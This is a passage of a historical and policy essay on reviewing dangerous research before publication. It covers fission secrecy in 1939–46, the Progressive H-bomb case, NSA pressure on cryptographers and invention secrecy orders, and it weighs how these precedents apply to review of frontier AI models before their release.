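# Reviewing research before it causes harm: precedents from nuclear physics, cryptography and biology, and their use for frontier AI

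## What it means to review research before it causes harm

In pre-publication review, someone examines a research result before it becomes public and can advise or require that it be changed, delayed or withheld. Physicists tried this with papers about nuclear fission in 1939. Since then, the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the United States, has asked to see cryptographers' manuscripts, and a government advisory panel has read papers on bird flu. In 2026, the White House told federal agencies to set up voluntary reviews of the most capable AI models before their release. These fields have little else in common, but all of them turned to review because anyone can copy a result once it is public and nobody can take it back. Reviewers therefore have to act before there is any harm to cite.

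Reviewers therefore act on a guess about misuse, and the guess is hard to check even afterwards. In the US National Academies' 2017 report *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences*, the committee's chairs noted that no serious biosecurity incidents had been publicly reported in the country since the anthrax letters of 2001. That record would look the same whether oversight had worked or hardly anyone had wanted to misuse the research.

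### Five points of control

Someone who wants to prevent misuse can step in at the funding stage, during the experiment, at publication, at product release, or when users ask for access.

A funder can decline to pay for research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding the areas of biology that the government considers most dangerous to national security. During the experiment, the laboratory can change how the work proceeds. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018), Alta Charo of the University of Wisconsin–Madison gave examples that included using a different experimental design and restricting personnel. At publication, an editor can ask for cuts or reject the paper. The journals of the European Molecular Biology Organization have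 an appointed board that includes people who know the security questions.

The White House chose release as the point of review for AI. Its executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, provides for developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before "other trusted partners" receive them, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*. The last point is access by users, where Congress acted in 2002 by requiring people who work with listed pathogens and toxins to register and undergo background checks.

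The earlier a review takes place, the less the reviewer knows about what the research will find. A funder sees only a proposal, which may not mention the surprising result that later causes concern. An editor sees the result itself, but late. Michele Garfinkel of the European Molecular Biology Organization told the 2018 workshop that publication is the last chance to catch a problem, and that oversight must already have failed if one gets that far. Even that may be too late, because scientists circulate drafts and discuss their work at meetings and seminars long before a journal prints anything. Some participants at the National Academies workshop also thought that posting papers online before peer review could considerably weaken journals as a checkpoint.

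Access controls are weak in a different way because they work better on objects than on knowledge. The rules on listed pathogens cover who may hold and ship the organisms but, as the 2017 National Academies report noted, set no requirements for publishing what a laboratory learns from them.

### Dual use, information hazards and prior restraint

"Dual use" has two meanings, and people who argue about it do not always notice which one they are using. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (Grinbaum and Adomaitis, 2023) distinguishes them. In export law, a dual-use item has both civil and military applications. In biology, the phrase refers to the dilemma posed by a single piece of work that may bring both a large public benefit and a large risk. Dual-use research of concern (DURC) is a term in the biological sense, for legitimate life sciences research whose results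 someone could directly misapply to do serious harm. The words "directly" and "serious" narrow the definition considerably. Grinbaum and Adomaitis observe that a kitchen knife also has good and bad uses, yet nobody holds the manufacturer responsible for knife crime. They suggest that one way to narrow the term is to require a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm.

An information hazard is a risk that arises from the spread of true information. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced a typology of these risks, and three of the types matter for review. A data hazard comes from specific information, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, when a capable reader can work out the details alone. For example, showing that a nuclear bomb is possible helps others build one. An attention hazard arises when someone points out a fact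 that is already public and so shows an adversary where to look.

The distinction matters for redaction, which means publishing a result without the details needed to repeat it. Redaction can remove a data hazard but not an idea hazard, and it may create an attention hazard, since a visible gap in a paper shows readers which part is valuable. Bostrom makes a similar point about clumsy suppression, which can lead an adversary to infer that the hidden idea is valuable. His paper lists ways knowledge can cause harm. He did not try to estimate how common or serious the harms are, or weigh them against the benefits of openness, so the list is not enough to decide whether a given result should be withheld.

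Prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it occurs. United States courts presume such orders to be unconstitutional. The government tested that presumption in 1979, when it went to court to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb. The presumption is one reason so much American review relies on contracts and requests. An agency doesn't need a court order to write a review clause into a grant or ask a researcher to wait.

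Rules for review also differ in what triggers them. A list-based rule applies only to named agents, experiments or technologies, while a risk-based rule applies to anything that could produce a described harmful outcome. The advantage of a list is that researchers can look up whether the rule applies, provided the list is short and public. But the Militarily Critical Technologies List, which American export officials used in the early 1980s, ran to about 700 pages and was partly classified, so some of the people it bound could not read all of it.

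Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes the new US federal policy as replacing a limited list of pathogens with an approach centred on the consequences of research. The new policy still uses a list, but of effects instead of organisms. According to Clemson University's notice to its researchers, *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), it defines dangerous gain-of-function research (work that gives an organism new or stronger properties, here ones that make it more harmful) by seven outcomes. This definition can cover a pathogen that nobody had thought to name, but it requires someone to predict what an experiment will do.

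### National Security Decision Directive 189

The main American rule on open research dates from the Cold War. By the early 1980s, officials in Washington believed that the Soviet Union was collecting useful technology from American laboratories. They had also come to doubt the old safeguards, because the American military lead seemed to be shrinking and industry was funding more research with both military and civilian uses. The government had lost its monopoly on new knowledge in some of these fields, which included microelectronics. Classification and contract terms had worked when the government was the customer, but it was unclear whether they covered companies and professors doing other work.

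The Defense Department began to stretch other powers to fill the gap, especially export controls, which require a licence to share certain technical data with foreigners. In August 1982 it forced papers to be withdrawn from an optics conference in San Diego a few days before the meeting. Physics Today reported that nearly 150 papers were withdrawn, while *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, a press article of the time, put the number at more than 90 of some 500. Physics Today added that many of the papers seemed likely to be cleared after all and published in the proceedings.

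A panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, was studying the problem that year at the request of the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation. In the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the panel agreed that the Soviet Union had obtained a substantial amount of American technology, but found a strong consensus that very little of it came from universities and open scientific communication. The panel wanted no restrictions on most university research, but recommended considering classification for work that would demonstrably lead to military products in a short time.

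The panel saw a small "gray area" between the two, limited to technologies that met all four of these conditions: the technology was developing fast, with a short path from basic science to use; it had direct military applications, or was dual-use and involved production techniques; its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term military benefit; and no country with weaker controls could supply the same information. For these cases the panel proposed pre-publication review. Researchers would send the manuscript to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time, and the agency would have 60 days to seek changes but no power to order them.

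The dispute over the gray area went on for three more years. In April 1985 the Pentagon restricted about 30 scientific papers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Putting Science in the Dark*, and the administration maintained that it could restrict sensitive unclassified work.

President Reagan ended that argument, at least on paper, in September with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985). Its central sentence is that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". Fundamental research means basic and applied science and engineering whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. If national security requires control of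 federally funded fundamental research, agencies must use classification. They must decide whether to classify the research before they award a grant, and must review their grants periodically. They may not otherwise restrict how the research is conducted or reported, except where a statute provides for it.

So the government rejected the gray area that its own panel had proposed. In *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, published in Physics Today, Lewis Branscomb, then chief scientist of IBM, welcomed the directive as a milestone but noted two ways an agency could still control research. It could classify a project, though many universities would then refuse the work. Or it could use powers that Congress had granted separately, chiefly the export control laws, and Branscomb thought this second route needed watching.

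The directive leaves much to voluntary restraint. It asks for a decision on classification before the research starts, when nobody knows the result. If an alarming result emerges during the work, most grants for unclassified technical research require the researcher to limit its spread and alert the agency. This safeguard depends on the scientist recognising the danger, which may not happen. The directive does not cover research without federal funding, and the government usually cannot classify such work because it can generally classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. The 2017 National Academies report lists two exceptions: information related to nuclear weapons, and patent applications whose disclosure might harm national security.

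Biology had even less formal control. The Congressional Research Service (2003) found that classification and export rules had mostly covered mathematics, engineering and the physical sciences, while scientists had regulated genetic engineering themselves.

Later administrations kept NSDD-189. Condoleezza Rice reaffirmed it as national security adviser after the September 2001 attacks, and Ashton Carter did so at the Defense Department in 2010. Current policy focuses more on the people and institutions that receive money than on what they publish. The research security measures in the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) include automated vetting of proposals and a ban on fundamental research funding for high-risk entities, such as companies on a federal list of Chinese military companies. The ban on funding dangerous biology is also fairly compatible with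 the directive, because if the government never funds an experiment, there is no federally funded result to restrict.

### Frontier models as results and as products

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer adjusts during training until the model performs well. A model's capabilities resemble research results in some ways. Its developers may discover a capability only by testing for it after training, much as an experimenter would, and news that the capability exists can encourage others to aim for it. The model is also easy to copy. If a company publishes the weights, a practice called open weights, anyone can run the model and no one can recall it. In other ways the model is a product. A company owns it, sells it and can run it on its own computers,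 where it sets the conditions of use, watches for abuse and can withdraw the service. This arrangement, called structured access, has no equivalent for a published paper.

American rules on research fit frontier AI badly. A model that a company builds with its own money, for sale, is neither federally funded nor fundamental research in the sense of NSDD-189, so the directive's promise of openness does not cover it. The directive's remedy is classification, but the government cannot ordinarily classify what it does not own or control. Branscomb read the policy as covering, in principle, non-proprietary research in corporate laboratories. On that reading, a paper that an AI company writes for open publication could be covered even if the model it describes is not. Review of the model itself depends largely on voluntary agreement. The June 2026 order rules out a mandatory licensing or preclearance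 requirement for AI models, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's summary, *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Grinbaum and Adomaitis would instead apply the biologists' framework to AI. They argue that nothing in the definition of dual-use research limits it to the life sciences, that a model's potential for misuse exists whether or not anyone has noticed it, and that research on powerful generative AI should count as dual-use research of concern (DURC). The first two claims seem right, but the third is too broad. Their adapted categories include persuasive disinformation, deepfakes and help with cyberattacks, and almost any capable general-purpose model can contribute to one of these, which raises the kitchen knife problem again.

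The White House's June order set a narrower scope for review. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026), three federal bodies develop a classified test of advanced cyber capabilities, and a model's score determines whether it becomes a "covered frontier model". This gives the reviewers something definite to measure. But the order repeats a fault of the old technologies list, because a developer without access to the classified test has to ask the government whether a model is covered.

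### Five questions for each case

One can compare a withheld physics paper with a delayed AI model by asking who reviewed each result, what triggered the review, what power the reviewer had, how long the result was withheld, and what downsides the review had.

For the San Diego conference, the Defense Department was the reviewer, and export controls gave it the occasion to review. Its power is harder to describe, because "review" covers very different things. The 1982 National Academies panel described a range from classification, which bars all unauthorised access, through export licences and clauses in research contracts, to voluntary agreements under which an agency can only negotiate. Even a reviewer with no legal power may get the result it wants, and extensive legal power is of no use if the review comes too late.

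How long a result stays withheld depends partly on how soon another group discovers it independently. Secrecy achieves little if a second laboratory is a few months behind, so the panel would restrict only information that could not be obtained from a less guarded country. Bostrom speculates that a country may be unable to use secrecy to stay more than about one generation of weapons ahead of its rivals, and that a larger lead may leak faster.

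The drawbacks of restricting research are the hardest to establish. The panel expected controls to slow scientific advance, raise costs for high-technology firms and weaken the training of new researchers, but these effects are difficult to trace to a particular withheld paper. The panel recommended that the government at least record and tabulate every restriction it imposed on scientific communication through contracts and other written agreements.

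## Nuclear secrecy, from the fission papers of 1939 to the Progressive case of 1979

Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in exile, was asking colleagues to keep nuclear results to themselves before anyone had discovered fission. In 1933 he saw that if a neutron could make some element give off two more neutrons, each of those could set off another nucleus, and the chain reaction would release enormous energy. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he proposed to the head of physics at Oxford that results in the dangerous area should circulate only among nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. The historian Weart writes in *Scientists with a secret* that the leading British physicists received the idea coolly. They thought the reaction was unworkable, which was true of the mechanisms Szilard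 then had in mind. They also suspected him of wanting money from the patent and found secrecy alien to science.

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium nuclei. Whether this could lead to a bomb depended on how many neutrons, if any, each splitting nucleus released. Szilard, by then in New York, took his worry to Enrico Fermi at Columbia University. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and took caution to mean playing the possibility down, while Szilard took it to mean assuming the worst and preparing for it.

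### Szilard's appeal and Joliot's refusal

On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose Paris laboratory was one of the few that could test whether fission releases neutrons. In the surviving letter, he wrote that physicists in New York were discussing whether to keep such results out of the journals, that they had reached no definite conclusion, and that he would cable if they did. In reminiscences printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard recalled a much stronger letter, in which he told Joliot that physicists should publish nothing if neutrons appeared. On 4 February Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned his own work on fission, but did not mention secrecy. After weeks without a cable, Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they reported in *Nature* that fission releases neutrons.

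The Columbia physicists had found the same thing, and sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and Edward Teller then pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi disliked the idea but agreed to go with the majority, and asked the journal to wait. When the French note appeared, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission. That number determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself, because some neutrons always escape or are absorbed without causing fission, and on average at least one from each fission has to split another nucleus. The Columbia group's estimate was about two, which made a chain reaction look barely possible. The true value is about 2.5.

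On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, a friend of Halban's, cabled a specific plan to Paris. Authors would send papers to journals as usual, the journals would delay printing them until it was safe, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Sending a paper to a journal would establish who had made the discovery first. Two leading British physicists promised support and expected *Nature* to cooperate. Niels Bohr doubted that the secret could be kept but went along with the plan. John Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, also went along with it.

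The French replied around 5 April that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, since an American news service had already reported neutron work by Richard Roberts's group in Washington. According to Weart, this was a mix-up, because Roberts had seen a few delayed neutrons, a side effect that could not sustain a chain reaction. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's official account of the bomb project, similarly attributes the refusal to a letter in the *Physical Review* submitted before all the Americans had joined the agreement.

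But Szilard cabled the next day to clear up the confusion, and Joliot still answered that he would publish, so the misunderstanding can't have been the whole reason. Joliot believed in an international fellowship of scientists. His group also feared that rivals would publish first, and that the money for developing nuclear power would then go elsewhere. As far as the group knew, two refugees on the edge of the Columbia physics department were behind the pact. Joliot's group doubted that everyone would keep to it or that private copies would stay out of Germany. Later in April Joliot wrote to Szilard that he accepted the principle of an agreement, but that it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to work on the question.

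*Nature* published the French estimate of between three and four neutrons per fission on 22 April. The figure was too high, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government. In Germany, one physicist wrote to the education ministry and two other scientists wrote to the War Office. By then the Columbia group had given up on secrecy and released its own papers. Weart judges that Szilard and his friends came very close to succeeding. That seems generous, since scientists in Germany had discovered fission themselves and could have counted the neutrons too. A pact would probably have gained some months.

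### Breit's committee

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American physicists kept publishing. By October, almost a hundred articles on it had appeared worldwide, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

Szilard meanwhile acted on his own. In February 1940 he asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication of his paper on how to build a reactor, and in April he persuaded a graduate student, Herbert Anderson, to hold back his doctoral thesis, which was already in proof. He also suggested to the government's uranium committee that young physicists who kept quiet should receive extra pay, because they were giving up publications their careers depended on. The committee took no action, though at its April meeting an admiral suggested that the scientists might censor themselves.

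Two papers that spring showed how much depended on authors noticing the danger in their work. Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a manuscript predicting that ordinary uranium in a reactor would turn into a new element, now called plutonium, that could itself undergo fission. Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb without realising it, and Szilard persuaded him to delay publication. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had reported the first step of the process Turner had predicted without connecting their work with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested against the letter's publication.

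Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a way around these problems. At an April meeting of a division of the National Research Council, he had proposed a censorship committee for American journals. The Council set up a "Reference Committee" under the mathematician Luther Eisenhart to cover every field of military interest, and Breit chaired its subcommittee on uranium. In a telephone interview summarised in AIP's *Gregory Breit* (1975), he recalled that he named the subcommittee after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium, and left Szilard off because some people were prejudiced against him.

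An author submitted a paper to a journal as usual, which fixed the paper's date. If the editor doubted whether to print it, he sent a copy to Breit, either directly or through Eisenhart. Breit mailed it to the subcommittee, whose members included Harold Urey and Eugene Wigner, and told the editor their decision. The journal printed papers the members thought harmless and held the rest, which could still circulate among a limited number of researchers. Breit told editors he expected to publish the held papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

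No law backed this arrangement, but 237 journals were cooperating within a year, according to the National Academies history. The committee succeeded partly because it had so little left to review. Smyth called the arrangement very successful, but added that most physicists soon went into war work and the flow of papers to the committee dropped almost to nothing. TIME reported during the war that the *Physical Review* had gone from two issues a month to one for lack of new research that was not secret.

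No complete count of the held papers seems to exist. *How the Discovery Papers on Plutonium Were Finally Published* (APS News, 2024) describes the nearest thing, a list Tate drew up in March 1946 of 18 letters and articles withheld at the *Physical Review*. Two of them, submitted in January and March 1941, announced the discovery of plutonium. They appeared in April 1946, and Ball (2004) notes in *Out in the open* that a footnote explained the five-year delay. The promise about credit held up well, since Glenn Seaborg and McMillan, two of the authors, shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for this work.

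The delay had no set end date, and it took an exchange of private letters to end it. Tate consulted the authors and then the president of the American Physical Society, who referred him to Richard Tolman, until recently head of the bomb project's declassification committee. Tate thought the letters to the editor contained nothing the Smyth Report had not already indicated, and he told Tolman that it was probably too late to stop them. Tolman answered that an article belonged to its author and that neither author nor editor had any legal duty to ask permission, although a prudent editor would take advice. He guessed that a few items might still need to be removed.

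### German graphite

The best-known argument that this secrecy helped concerns graphite. Fission releases fast neutrons, but slow ones are far better at splitting the rare form of uranium that sustains the reaction. A reactor running on natural uranium therefore needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was cheap, while the main alternative, heavy water, was very scarce. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Anderson measured carbon's neutron absorption and found it was low. When Szilard asked Fermi not to publish the result, Fermi lost his temper, but George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia, eventually took Szilard's side.

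Weart argues that publishing the number might have changed the course of the war. German experiments led to the opposite conclusion, and the German programme gave up on carbon in favour of heavy water, of which it never had enough.

Later work has weakened this argument considerably. Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the German reports and recalculated the results. In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen let neutrons spread through a sphere of graphite bricks made by Siemens. They measured the diffusion length $L$, which reflects how far neutrons travel before something absorbs them, and found 36 centimetres. The absorption per atom follows from

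$$\sigma_a = \frac{1}{3N^2\sigma_s L^2}$$

where $N$ is the number of atoms in a given volume and $\sigma_s$ measures how readily carbon scatters neutrons. The result was 9.2 millibarns (a barn is the physicists' unit for the effective target area of a nucleus). Bothe burned some of the graphite, attributed 1.7 millibarns to impurities in the ash, and was left with 7.5 for carbon itself. Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3. Bothe concluded that carbon would hardly do as a moderator.

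Bothe was wrong about pure carbon, for which the modern value is close to Heisenberg's. One cause was an inaccurate figure for scattering, which put both the German and American measurements out by about a fifth, since Fermi used nearly the same figure. The other was contamination by boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly. A colleague had told Bothe that tests found no boron, and chemists did not learn until the 1950s how some of it escapes when graphite burns. However, Park and colleagues think Bothe was right about German graphite. With modern constants, the Siemens graphite comes out at 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 to 5.5 for the American samples of 1942.

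The difference came mostly from the raw material. American manufacturers had an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Siemens had lost its imports of American coke in January 1940. EPJ's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program*, a summary of the same research, adds that Fermi's tests in January 1941 were as discouraging as Bothe's, and that graphite became practical in America only with the low-boron coke found later that year.

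Publishing the American figure for carbon could not have supplied Germany with better coke, but it might have given German physicists a reason to look for some, because they would have learned that the fault lay in the impurities and not in the carbon. They nearly found this out anyway. Some months after Bothe's experiment, Wilhelm Hanle at Göttingen detected the boron, but Bothe apparently never learned of the result directly. Park and colleagues calculate that with Hanle's figure and a better scattering value, Bothe would have arrived at 5.0 millibarns for carbon, almost exactly the 4.9 that the American project used. Poor communication within the German programme may therefore have mattered as much as Columbia's decision not to publish.

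Keeping the Columbia measurement secret also misled allies. The French physicists who escaped to England in 1940 were committed to heavy water, and the British followed them in considering carbon an unlikely choice. Weart suggests that knowing the measurement could have led them to a different approach as well.

### Flerov and the silent journals

The secrecy itself alerted Georgy Flerov, a young physicist serving in the Red Army, to American fission research. Flerov had helped discover that uranium nuclei sometimes split without being hit by a neutron. Early in 1942 he looked through foreign journals and found nothing on fission, and no papers by Fermi, Szilard, Teller and others. He concluded that American research had become secret, and wrote to Stalin urging the Soviet Union to start work on a uranium bomb.

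The historian David Holloway has written that the American physicists unwittingly alerted their Soviet colleagues by keeping quiet. Igor Golovin, a colleague of the Soviet project's scientific head, similarly claimed that the lack of any American response to the discovery of spontaneous fission helped convince the Soviets that a bomb was under way. JF Ptak Science Books quotes his claim from a book by the American physicist Herbert York.

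It is less certain how much Flerov's inference mattered. According to Scientific Russia's short profile of him, *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he returned from the front only in 1943, after intelligence had confirmed the Western work. Soviet agents had obtained British reports on the bomb in 1941, before he wrote his letter, so Moscow would have known without him. His reasoning is still a clear case of an attention hazard. Breit's committee might have hidden the gap in publications by allowing a steady supply of dull fission papers, but by 1942 nearly everyone who could have written them was working on weapons.

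### Restricted data

Tolman's advice to Tate, that an article belonged to the physicist who wrote it, was soon out of date. Congress was then writing a law to govern atomic energy in peacetime. The first draft, which Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945, let basic science circulate freely and allowed restrictions only on related technical information. After news broke in early 1946 of Soviet spying on atomic work in the United States and Canada, McMahon's committee dropped this distinction and changed the title of the bill's section on information from "Dissemination of Information" to "Control of Information".

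The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called restricted data. It covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power, except what the new Atomic Energy Commission decided could be published safely. Information ordinarily becomes secret only when an official decides to classify it, but restricted data is secret from the moment it exists until an official acts to make it public. Officials called such information "born classified". The definition has no exception for people outside the government, so on a literal reading a private citizen working independently can create a state secret.

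Outsiders were already getting close to doing so. Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* describes physicists in Pennsylvania who started from the Smyth Report and reasoned their way into areas it had left out for security. By early 1946 they had compiled their seminar notes into a volume for publication. The Senate committee conceded in its report that other nations could and would discover the same facts, and that secrecy gave temporary protection that weakened by the day.

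In 1954 Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 to let private companies into nuclear power. The new Act kept the category of restricted data and added weapon design to its definition. Disclosing such data remained a crime if the person had reason to believe that this would injure the United States or give an advantage to a foreign nation. The government could ask a court to stop a disclosure in advance, but for 25 years no court had to decide whether that power applied to a journalist who had never held a secret document.

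### United States v. Progressive

Howard Morland, a freelance journalist with little scientific training, set out to learn how a hydrogen bomb works from encyclopaedias, public reports, visits to weapons factories and conversations with people in the industry. He wanted to show that secrecy kept the public from debating nuclear policy. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to print the result as "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It—Why We're Telling It". Early in 1979 its editors sent the draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that it contained restricted data and offered to rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

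Judge Robert Warren issued a temporary order against publication on 9 March and a preliminary injunction, meant to last until a trial, on 26 March. The injunction was a prior restraint, so the government had to overcome a heavy presumption against it. In 1971 it had failed to do so over the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren distinguished that case on three grounds: the Pentagon Papers were historical, the government had not shown convincingly how they would harm national security, and no statute had authorised an injunction, as the Atomic Energy Act did in this case. The Supreme Court had long accepted that a government could stop publication of troop ship movements in wartime, and Warren thought the design of a hydrogen bomb belonged in the same narrow exception.

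Warren did not think the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since only a country with a large industrial base could build such a weapon. But he found that Morland had combined concepts that did not appear together in public sources, and that this might let a medium-sized nation develop one faster. He saw no reason citizens needed the technical details to debate policy, and proposed that a panel of mediators negotiate the cuts. The government agreed, but the magazine did not. Warren reasoned that a mistaken injunction would seriously infringe the freedom of the press, whereas a mistaken refusal "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

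That last step is weak because Warren compared the size of the two harms without seriously trying to estimate how likely the second was. By that method, a government will always win if it can describe a large enough catastrophe, however unlikely. The evidence was also hard to test, because much of it was secret and the court heard it in private. And by going to court, officials revealed that Morland had got something important right.

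The injunction then began to fail in practice. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a report on hydrogen weapons on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified it by mistake. The government withdrew the report, and Warren left the injunction in place. Over the summer Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, worked out much of the same design and described it in a long letter to a senator, with copies to newspapers. On 16 September the *Madison Press Connection*, a small daily in the magazine's city, printed the letter. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

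The appeal judges had heard argument on 13 September and had not yet ruled, so no higher court has decided whether Congress can make a private person's ideas secret from the moment they are conceived, or whether facts that are each public become restricted data when someone combines them. Warren's opinion is one trial judge's preliminary ruling and does not bind other courts. In the final settlement, a year later, the government promised not to prosecute anyone and released about 95 per cent of the sealed court papers. Warren refused to remove his orders from the record, and the defendants had to pay legal costs of about $250,000. The restricted data provisions remain in force.

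### Why the wartime system held and the later one gave way

Breit could cover most of the field with the cooperation of one editor, because nearly every important American physics paper passed through Tate's office. In early 1939 only two groups, in New York and Paris, were doing the crucial neutron experiment. The physicists also came to believe in the danger themselves. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote to Breit in 1940 that he would have opposed any such procedure six months earlier. The war had changed his mind, and German troops were then chasing the remains of the French army. An author who agreed to delay publication kept his claim to the discovery and could often go on working with colleagues who knew about it.

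By 1979 none of this applied. Hydrogen bombs were more than 25 years old, thousands of people had worked on them, and an amateur could collect pieces of the design from public sources. Morland and Hansen had not been entrusted with the secret, had no careers that depended on keeping it, and regarded publication as a public service. An injunction against one magazine did not stop a stranger who had reached the same result independently, whereas Breit's editors could have held a second paper as easily as the first.

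Scarce materials mattered in both periods. German physicists lacked pure coke and heavy water, regardless of what they read in the journals. Anyone who learned the principle of the hydrogen bomb from *The Progressive* still needed plutonium or enriched uranium, and a working fission bomb as the trigger. Nobody has publicly traced a weapons programme to Morland's article, probably in large part because of those obstacles.

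## Cryptography and voluntary review by the National Security Agency

The judge in the *Progressive* case could rely on a statute that made weapon designs secret. The National Security Agency (NSA) had no such law for research on codes, as Foley (2019) points out in *Regulating Contested Reality*. Until the 1970s it hardly needed one, because few people outside government studied cryptography. Then banks and other companies began connecting their computers and wanted to keep the traffic private, and a handful of academics took it up.

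In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. The next year Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT found a practical method, now known as RSA. The receiver picks two large prime numbers, $p$ and $q$, and publishes their product $n$ along with a second number $a$. The sender turns the message into a number $m$ and sends the remainder when $m^a$ is divided by $n$. Someone who knows $p$ and $q$ can easily recover $m$, but nobody knew a practical way to do it from $n$ alone. In 1983 the mathematician Susan Landau explained in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that a computer could check within fifteen seconds whether a fifty-digit number was prime, while factoring a random hundred-digit number was essentially infeasible.

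The NSA had missed an early chance to stop this work. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which was funding Rivest, had shown the agency his proposal. According to the NSA's declassified history of the period, the proposal was worded so generally that the reviewers saw no threat and returned it without comment. Government cryptologists had discovered the same technique about five years earlier and still regarded it as secret.

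### A letter to the engineers

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to the society about its coming symposium in Ithaca, New York, where academics planned to present several of the new results. He pointed out that the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) covered cryptographic systems, and argued that many of the papers needed government approval before publication. Meyer gave only his home address, but a reporter for *Science* soon found that he worked for the NSA.

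The agency denied any part in the letter. Foley and others describe a broader campaign against academic work, but Wallerstein (1982) reports in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to the Corson panel's report, that a Senate committee found Meyer had acted on his own initiative. The NSA history agrees, but adds that Meyer had already been pushing the idea inside the agency, where officials were considering it among several ways to keep cryptography from becoming public.

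A private letter was enough to make universities cautious. On the advice of MIT's lawyers, Rivest temporarily stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper. Stanford's general counsel advised Hellman to present his students' papers at the symposium himself, so that the university could support the speaker. Hellman recalls in SciLogs' *The Professor vs. the NSA* that the students stood beside him and said nothing. The symposium went ahead, and the government took no action.

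### Secrecy orders on private inventions

That October the University of Wisconsin's patent foundation applied for a patent on an encryption device by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later the Patent and Trademark Office ordered Davida not to disclose the device's principles to anyone except federal agents, under threat of two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The office gave no reason or end date and did not say whether he could appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received a similar order for a cheap voice scrambler they hoped to sell.

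Both orders were issued under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951. The Patent Office compares applications with a list of subjects that interest the defence agencies and sends them the ones that match. If an agency head believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must issue a secrecy order, which blocks the patent and forbids the inventor to reveal the invention. The office can try to persuade the agency to drop the request, for example by showing that the idea has already been published, but it cannot refuse to issue the order. An order lasts a year, and the agency can renew it.

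The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found almost no check on this power, which covers private inventions as well as the government's own. No court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified, and agency heads had delegated the decision far down the ranks. The Act entitles inventors to compensation, but they had filed only 29 claims with the Defense Department since 1945, or about one for every thousand orders that the armed services' patent board had requested. Orders normally had to be renewed each year, but they stayed in force without review during the national emergency that President Truman declared in 1950, which for the purposes of the Act lasted until March 1979.

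Some secrecy orders have lasted for decades. In the same month as Davida's application, Gerald Ross applied for a patent on a way to defeat radar jamming, and he received it in June 2014. Aftergood (2014), in *Invention Secrecy Orders Reach a 20 Year High*, counted 5,520 orders in effect in September 2014.

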